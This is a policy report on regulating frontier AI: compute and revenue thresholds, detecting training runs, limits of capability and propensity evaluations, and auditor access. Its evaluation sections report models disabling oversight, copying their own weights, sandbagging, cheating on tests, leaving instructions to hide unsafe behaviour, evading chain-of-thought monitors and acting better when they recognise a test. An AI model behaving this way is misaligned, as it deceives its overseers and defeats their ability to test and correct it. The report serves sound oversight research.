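Investors fund Rowan. Over the same period it has spent $12 billion developing AI and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which its staff use for research. Its only revenue is $30 million from consulting. Rowan has spent enough for the top tier but hasn't earned enough even for the middle one, which requires more than $50 million in revenue, so it remains an ordinary frontier developer. It would have to report serious safety incidents and publish a report if it released the model, but it would not have to publish a safety framework, register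 with the government or submit to any outside assessment.

If Rowan's consulting income doubled to $60 million, Rowan would become a large developer. It would need more than $5 billion in revenue to join Larch in the top tier, even though its model took more computation than Larch's and may well be more capable.

The Rowan example is plausible. When former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the company announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. A company with that plan could spend billions of dollars over several years before selling anything.

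The word "and" causes the problem. Revenue is a fair sign that a company can afford to comply, but so is $12 billion of spending. Anthropic's proposed framework would instead cover a company with a very large model if either its yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or its yearly AI research spending is above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Rowan spends about $4 billion a year, so it would be covered if most of that counted as research.

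The two-part tests also leave out companies with high revenue but relatively low AI spending. A retailer with $100 billion in revenue that spent $800 million on AI over three years could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and stay out of the large tier. This will become easier as training gets cheaper.

Both tests count a company together with its affiliates, which should stop it from avoiding coverage by moving sales or research into a separate firm. But the FRONTIER Act defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this wording could exclude a parent company that owns a developer directly. It is probably a drafting error, and worth correcting before a company exploits it.

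### How a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Other rates are possible, so take 3 times a year as a moderate assumption and 6 times as a fast one. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, then matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP will, after t years, require

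C(t) = 10^26 / g^t

After two years, this gives:

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed | Time on 20,000 chips | Rental cost at $2 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 145 days | $140 million |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 16 days | $15 million |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4 days | $4 million |

In both cases that assume improvement, the developer builds a model as capable as the one that originally triggered the law, but an American threshold of 10^26 no longer covers it. At the faster rate, the model also falls below the EU's threshold. Cheaper chips would cut the cost further.

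Whether this is a problem depends on the threshold's purpose. If the aim is to watch the most advanced models of the day, it doesn't much matter that older abilities now take less compute to reach, and the threshold should rise with the frontier. If the aim is to cover any model that could help someone kill thousands of people, the threshold should fall, because such a model is just as dangerous when it is two years behind the frontier. Better defences may reduce the danger in the meantime, but legislators can't count on that when writing the statute.

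Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. But the same section lets the official only raise the threshold, and the review every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted. If a developer in 2028 needed just 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to match a dangerous model from 2026, the official would have to cut the threshold to about a tenth of its present level to follow the instruction, but any reduction would need a new Act of Congress.

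The one-way rule has some merit, because companies can plan around it and an ambitious official can't use it to extend federal oversight to start-ups and universities. The European Commission, by contrast, can move its threshold up or down. In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

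The number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. In 2017 only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP, and by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds* appeared, over 200 had. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, it grows tenfold, which is the gap between the EU and American thresholds, in about a year and a half.

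The EU has met this problem first because its threshold is lower. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, but it had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

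So a fixed compute threshold eventually covers many models that are far from the frontier, while missing efficient ones that are as capable as earlier frontier models. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, it would exempt many unremarkable models, along with any efficient model that deserved attention. It could then designate that model to bring it back in. The Under Secretary would have no such power under section 3(f), so the FRONTIER Act depends much more on setting the right threshold.

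### Distillation and computation at the time of use

A developer can also stay under a threshold by building on somebody else's computation. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose the student has 10^11 parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a teacher with 10^12 parameters generates a tenth of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, even if training the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

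The Commission's guidelines expressly exclude the computation used to train a teacher model from its student's total. If one company made both models, the Commission might still treat the student as a later stage of the teacher, because it regards everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. It could not do so if a rival trained the student. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation. A student that began with random parameters is not obviously a modification of its teacher, so even a very large developer might argue that its safety framework doesn't cover its distilled models.

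Adding the teacher's training computation to the student's total would make the rule too broad. A start-up that pays for a teacher's answers cannot know how much computation the teacher's training used, and anyone who trains on recent web pages will pick up some text that a model wrote. New York's legislature took a more practical approach in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, before later amendments. That version covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

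California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied a compute threshold to fine-tuning someone else's model. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a new covered model. With less than that, it would have remained a derivative of the original.

Computation spent at the time of use escapes all these thresholds. A model often does better if it can reason at length before answering, or try a task many times and keep the best result. Suppose it succeeds at breaking into a certain kind of computer system in 5% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

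1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that many improvements made after pre-training, including fine-tuning and better prompting, raise performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some raise it more than a twentyfold increase would. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

A threshold probably could not include computation at the time of use, because users decide how many attempts to pay for, and they do so long after the law has classified the model. Developers also rarely publish what they know about this computation.

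### Regulating the company, or the capability

Because of these difficulties, some people have rejected the individual run as the trigger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering companies instead. The trigger might be a developer's total yearly spending on AI research or computation. Dean Ball wrote the paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan shortly before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

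Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a modern AI system may combine several models with other software, and that its abilities depend partly on how much computation it uses when it runs. A rule about training one model misses much of this. Some risks at a frontier company also don't come from a model's properties. For example, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a rival might steal an unpublished training method. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, because their products change too quickly for product-by-product rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, so a regulator could get to know each one.

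Company-based rules would handle distillation well, since a company that spent enough would be covered whatever the size of its latest model. They would also remove developers' incentive to stop a run just below 10^26 FLOP. A regulator could follow a developer's work continuously, including the internal use and reinforcement learning that caused trouble at OpenAI this year.

But a spending threshold can also become outdated as costs fall. If a capability that costs $140 million today costs $4 million in two years, a newcomer could build it on a budget far too small to trigger the law. A high spending threshold might also cover a company that spends billions on self-driving cars and has never trained a general-purpose model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and uses will still have a place. The FRONTIER Act already combines the approaches, since a training run brings a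 company under the law and the company's finances then determine how much it has to do. The Rowan example shows how much a company's duties depend on the financial test, even in a bill that has moved most of the way towards regulating companies.

A capability trigger is based directly on the abilities people worry about. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he would prefer one, and OpenAI's proposal of last month relies on one. But if a law applies only to models that can help build a biological weapon, a developer can't be sure whether it is covered until it has done the tests that the law was supposed to require. It can't do those tests before pre-training, because there is no model to test yet.

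The EU gets round this by using both. The AI Act's underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and computation only creates a presumption that they do. But the European Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so a model could stop qualifying on this test because its competitors had improved, while remaining just as useful to a terrorist. A capability trigger set at a fixed level of danger would avoid that, provided evaluators could measure the level reliably.

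Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act may add another kind of trigger, based on what a company does with a model. According to Lau and colleagues, the revision includes disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These requirements could cover Rowan if Trahan applies them to every frontier developer and not just to the upper tiers.

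### How a regulator learns of a run

A threshold is useless if the authorities don't know a run is taking place, and they would mostly have to learn about it from the developer.

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers book their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The provider must report the amount of computation to two significant figures and explain its method. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and impose a fine. These duties apply only to models placed on the EU market, so a company that trained a model in California purely for its own research, with no plan to offer it in Europe,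 would probably not have to notify the Commission.

The FRONTIER Act has a register of large frontier developers. These companies may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they have filed an up-to-date disclosure statement. The statement must include the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people to contact. It doesn't have to include when a run will begin, how much computation it will use or where the chips are. An official reading the register would find Larch listed but no entry for Rowan. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company spending billions.

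Cloud providers could also report on large training runs, in addition to the developers themselves. Under Biden's executive order, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule in 2024 that would have required developers and cloud companies to report on models above certain thresholds, including planned training. Another proposed rule would have made cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that might help in cyberattacks. Both rules were left in doubt when Trump revoked the order.

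A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may not know how heavily the customer uses them, or whether the customer is training a model or answering users' questions. It can still calculate the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed. If 20,000 chips ran at full speed for 145 days, they would perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations, so that customer might have crossed the 10^26 threshold, and it is worth asking whether it did. A customer with 1,000 chips would need more than three years at full speed to reach the threshold. A developer could hide a large run from any one provider by dividing the work among several, but not from a regulator that added up their reports. Developers with their own data centres have no cloud provider to report on them.

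Records of chip sales would help with those. The United States already collects some because it restricts exports of advanced chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records released in November show that the Department of Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

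Officials designed this system to keep chips from certain buyers, and it doesn't record what anybody trains. It also has gaps. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, for suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department. For a regulator interested in training runs, the most useful fact in such records would be how many chips each developer has. A company with 100,000 chips of the kind used in the examples above could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. If it had reported no run in a year, an inspector would have good reason to ask how it had been using them.

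## What evaluations can and cannot establish

A regulator who learns of a training run can ask an evaluator to examine the model. If the regulator then refuses a licence or orders a halt because of the result, the developer can challenge the decision, so the finding has to be solid enough to defend. Evaluators produce four kinds of evidence, which differ a good deal in the conclusions they can support.

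### Four kinds of evidence

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. The evaluator sets a task with a checkable result, such as breaking into a practice network, and records whether the model succeeds. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks over 10 business days to test whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up the company's research. One task was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check the model against any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

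A propensity test examines what a model tends to do, especially whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. The evaluator gives the model a goal and some tools in a simulated setting, then watches how it pursues the goal. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists five models, including OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.1, that deceived people in such tests. Among other things, models switched off oversight mechanisms, tried to copy their own parameters elsewhere and did badly on purpose in capability tests.

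Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, measures how often a model games a test's scoring instead of doing the task. It recorded rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash over 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference between the models. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make such results informative beyond the settings tested.

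A safeguard test checks the protections around a model. Testers try to get the model to help with something it should refuse (a jailbreak), or hide instructions in a document it will read (a prompt injection). Across 15 prompt-injection attacks, Gray Swan put the probability of compromise at 94.3% for the weakest model, from Nvidia, and 2.3% for the strongest, Gemini 4 Argon. If each attempt were independent and had a 2.3% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, concedes that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release, when many more people are looking for them.

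Finally, an evaluator can review the developer's own evidence. The Forum describes three ways to do this: running the developer's tests again, checking whether they measure what the developer thinks they do, and examining the whole argument from the results to the conclusion. For instance, a reviewer might ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology.

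A review can uncover things that no test of a released model would. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the speed of its research, described in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR then spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential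 RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that scores from public models alone would not have settled the matter, because the clearest evidence of acceleration came from models Anthropic had not released.

METR's central estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that the pace had doubled, but it said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. Much of the evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic also used its contractual right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the judgement largely on trust. Some reviewers see much less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and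 called their review relatively lightweight.

### How METR's time horizon works

The best-known capability measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of tasks a model can do as the time a skilled person would need to do them. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR starts with a collection of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can score. In January METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8). For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses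 experts' estimates.

The model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance is one half. Suppose a hypothetical model has h = 4 hours and b = 1. The curve gives it an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, so a regulator who cared about reliable performance would get a very different number from one who cared about occasional success.

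The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model works unaided, and models usually finish much faster. A two-hour horizon means roughly even odds on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

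The curve can also fit badly where there are few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes even though the model succeeded at nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. METR also warns that its task collection can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

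### GPT-5.6 Sol and a fixed limit

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

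The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR said none of these numbers was a robust measurement.

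If a law had set a limit of 40 hours, one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's usual rule, though the interval reached the limit. It would have failed under either of the other rules. The model's legality would have depended on a scoring choice that the legislature had probably never considered.

There are reasons to count a run in which the model cheated as a success and reasons to count it as a failure. A model that steals the answer has not done the work, so counting the run as a success overstates its engineering skill. But finding the answer key is also a skill, and a worrying one after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test's scoring worked. The usual rule counts cheating as failure, so if a limit depends on the measured time horizon, a model that cheats more gets a lower horizon and looks safer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much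 its testers couldn’t measure it* observed that GPT-5.6 Sol, with a horizon of 11.3 hours, looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos.

Based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It therefore did not think the model met the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below the lower "High" level.

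A sensible regulator would have treated the horizon measurement as inconclusive, asked for another test with the loopholes closed, and looked at other evidence in the meantime. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a retest might have helped. A statute with a fixed limit would have to allow for inconclusive results and specify whether training may continue until they are resolved. That choice depends partly on how much harm false alarms would do.

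Imprecision matters less when a model is far from the limit. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at between 75 and 350 minutes. Even the top of that range is well below a 40-hour limit. METR could still call the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because nothing important had changed in its design or training incentives. With a range that wide, it would be hard to tell whether a model near the limit had crossed it, which is when a regulator most needs the measurement.

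### Test tasks and real work

The full title of METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results suggest that a model's long time horizon on automatically scored tasks is a poor guide to its performance on work where success is harder to define.

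Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can mark them, and that forecasts based on METR's horizon greatly overestimate what models can do in real research. OpenAI's figures give him some support. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

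OpenAI acknowledges that these figures have their own flaw. As models improve, staff may give them different work, so the mix of tasks changes over time. A regulator can also learn little about hacking from these figures. An intruder can check whether they have got into a system as easily as a program can mark a test, so a benchmark that exaggerates a model's research skill may exaggerate its hacking skill much less.

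### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. If it behaves better during a propensity test, the results will make it look safer than it is. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that models have become so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

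The clearest measurement comes from a 2025 project by Apollo Research and OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. When they removed passages about possibly being in a test, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is evidence that believing it was in a test caused o3 to behave better, rather than just correlating with better behavior.

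Measurements from 2026 suggest that models also recognise tests without saying so in writing. Anthropic found written signs of evaluation awareness in its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 0.8%, and unwritten signs at a rate of 6.5% when it examined the model's internal state. Using a later technique that translates internal states into text, Anthropic found such signs in 16% of cases where the model had never mentioned a test. The three figures come from different methods, so they don't show a trend. However, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading systems that monitor its chain of thought.

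This makes Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra harder to interpret. OpenAI may have trained the model to game tests less, or the model may have become better at recognising tests designed to detect gaming. METR anticipated this difficulty in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator who relied on propensity scores alone would find the same drop reassuring.

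### The case for access to internals

An evaluator with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect or change the model's internals, including its parameters and its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to defeat a safeguard, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its training has hidden, and look for the cause of a failure. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

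In May 2026 Apollo Research, working with AVERI, applied the argument to evaluation awareness. A model that can deceive people and recognise tests could look harmless until its release. Reading its chain of thought reveals only what it writes, and training may stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing the goal. Activations are harder to disguise through training, so Apollo wants evaluators to be able to examine them. It also wants evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions of it with fewer safeguards.

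Apollo also requests access for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. A researcher can find a pattern of activations associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo argues that outside evaluators should have whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This is Apollo's most persuasive demand, because a developer that thought it needed a technique to trust its own tests would struggle to argue that outside evaluators don't need it.

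Developers worry about theft, and the Frontier Model Forum holds that they should protect their training data and parameters and give an assessor only the minimum information necessary. Apollo replies that evaluators could work in isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to future research. Access to a model's internals would give evaluators better evidence about deception, but they would still have to interpret it. An activation pattern linked to recognizing a test may sometimes mean something else, and suppressing it may disturb the model in other ways.

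### What a failed search shows

One success under controlled conditions is enough to show that a model can break into a realistic computer system, provided the success is genuine and not the result of a leaked answer. If the model fails, the evaluator knows only that it failed under those conditions. To infer that the model lacks the capability, the evaluator must have tested it at full strength, with good tools, enough computation, skilled prompting, no safety training that makes it refuse, and ideally some fine-tuning on similar tasks.

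Even then, the number of attempts matters. If a model fails all n independent attempts, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all six of the attempts METR makes at each task, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is still about 39%. It takes about 300 attempts, all failures, to bring that bound down to 1%. Six failures therefore cannot rule out a model that would succeed one time in three, which could be enough for an attacker who can try again. METR gets around this by pooling many tasks when it estimates a model's time horizon, but pooling doesn't help if the worry is about one particular dangerous act.

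Negative results are weaker still when the test is short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release, NPR reported. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted. SecureBio could still have found a dangerous ability in four days, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence that the model lacked it than the same result after four weeks.

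A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. It also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether anything could have made the results misleading. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* that both steps increased its confidence in the result, but warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved. Reviewing a model's written reasoning is less reassuring if the model evades such monitoring.

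### Whether the science can support certification

Certifying a model as safe means predicting how it will behave in untested settings, and several evaluators doubt that they can do this. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who works on evaluation, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. A system of many agents has more sources of variation than a single model. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said it was hard to tell at any given time whether the evaluations were sufficient, though he considers their results among the best safety evidence the industry has. The Frontier Model Forum says that, without technical standards, evaluators design their tests differently and their results are hard to compare.

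Evaluators are also short of staff and time. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes someone at METR who calls the organisation "woefully under-resourced" and says it is struggling to build benchmarks fast enough while also developing the science that risk assessment needs.

A law need not require a certificate or a score. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what an alternative might look like. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether the companies' AI agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents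 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

That conclusion did not have to rest on any single measurement. If the evidence about motive is weak, as it will be when models recognise tests, the reviewers can assume the worst and ask whether monitoring would catch an attempt to cause harm. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes this among its proposed questions, asking whether a developer's agents could get away with serious harm. It also asks whether training may be suppressing the evidence of worse misalignment.

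A reviewer can also audit the developer's conduct, which is much easier. Ordinary records and interviews can show whether the company ran the tests it promised, or whether it trained the model on its own chain of thought, which might teach the model to hide its intentions. A regulator could penalise a company for skipping a test or misreporting a result without having to determine the model's time horizon.

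Reviewing evidence requires judgement, so reviewers may disagree. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times during its 11 weeks there. But if the law required a developer to show that a run was acceptably safe, an evaluator would not need to prove that the model was dangerous. It could report that the developer's evidence was too weak, as it would be for some models.

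## Access inside the company and the right to publish

An evaluator needs to see a developer's evidence before judging it weak. The developer decides how much an outsider sees and usually has some say over what the outsider may publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these terms are set in individually negotiated contracts that the public can rarely read. But Anthropic and OpenAI described their terms in some detail in October and November 2026, and the differences between them matter to anyone drafting a law.

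### Levels of access

Anyone with an account has black-box access to a released model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, defines two levels above that. With grey-box access, an evaluator can see some of the model's inner workings, such as its activations or its logits (the scores it gives to each possible next token). White-box access covers the parameters, architecture, training data and developer's documentation. Other researchers count activations as white-box, so a contract that grants "white-box access" without defining it could lead to a dispute.

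These terms mostly cover access to the model, but to judge a company, an evaluator also needs access to its records and staff. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Someone who queried the released model might never notice this. With checkpoints, an evaluator could find out roughly when the behaviour began. Reinforcement learning records, which include the model's reasoning and the reward for each attempt, could show whether the scoring had encouraged it. Only staff and internal documents could show who at OpenAI had noticed and what they did next.

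An outsider's access can therefore extend to some or all of the following:

- a released model, as customers see it;
- unreleased models and checkpoints, perhaps without safeguards and with the raw chain of thought;
- parameters and activations, with the ability to change them;
- training data, training records and alerts from monitoring systems;
- internal documents, staff messages and conversations with employees.

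An evaluator can have access to company data and interviews without having access to a model's parameters. METR's recent study of research at Anthropic relied on such data and interviews, and its main conclusions did not depend on inspecting parameters.

### Keeping the access secure

Each kind of access gives a thief another way in. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, discovery of ways round its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that outlasts the evaluation. In a matrix, they rate the severity of each risk for six types of access, from simple queries to the developer's computing infrastructure. They also propose technical, procedural and contractual protections and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Most follow familiar security rules, such as giving people only the access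 their task needs and ending it on a set date. For example, an evaluator studying rewards in a training run does not need to copy the parameters.

Attackers have already targeted METR. The evaluator disclosed in August that they had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

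RUSI's work is a limited basis for law. Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and had Google's support. They call their severity ratings indicative and leave government regulators out of the analysis. If a law gave a state agency the same access, someone would still have to assess what an intruder could take from the agency.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Another suggestion is to have an AI system summarise or analyse material that the company won't share directly. That is harder to rely on here, because the auditors may be checking whether the company's models deceive people, and they would have to trust the model that wrote the summary.

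### AVERI's assurance levels

Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, led *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has more than 40 co-authors. Some work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, the kind of organisation that would carry out the audits. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

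Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

- At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best practice in the industry in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
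- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is yet technically or organisationally feasible.

A law requiring auditors to guarantee a company's honesty would demand something that even the field's advocates think nobody can yet do. AAL-2 is a more realistic requirement, though legislators would have to specify which records and staff it covers.

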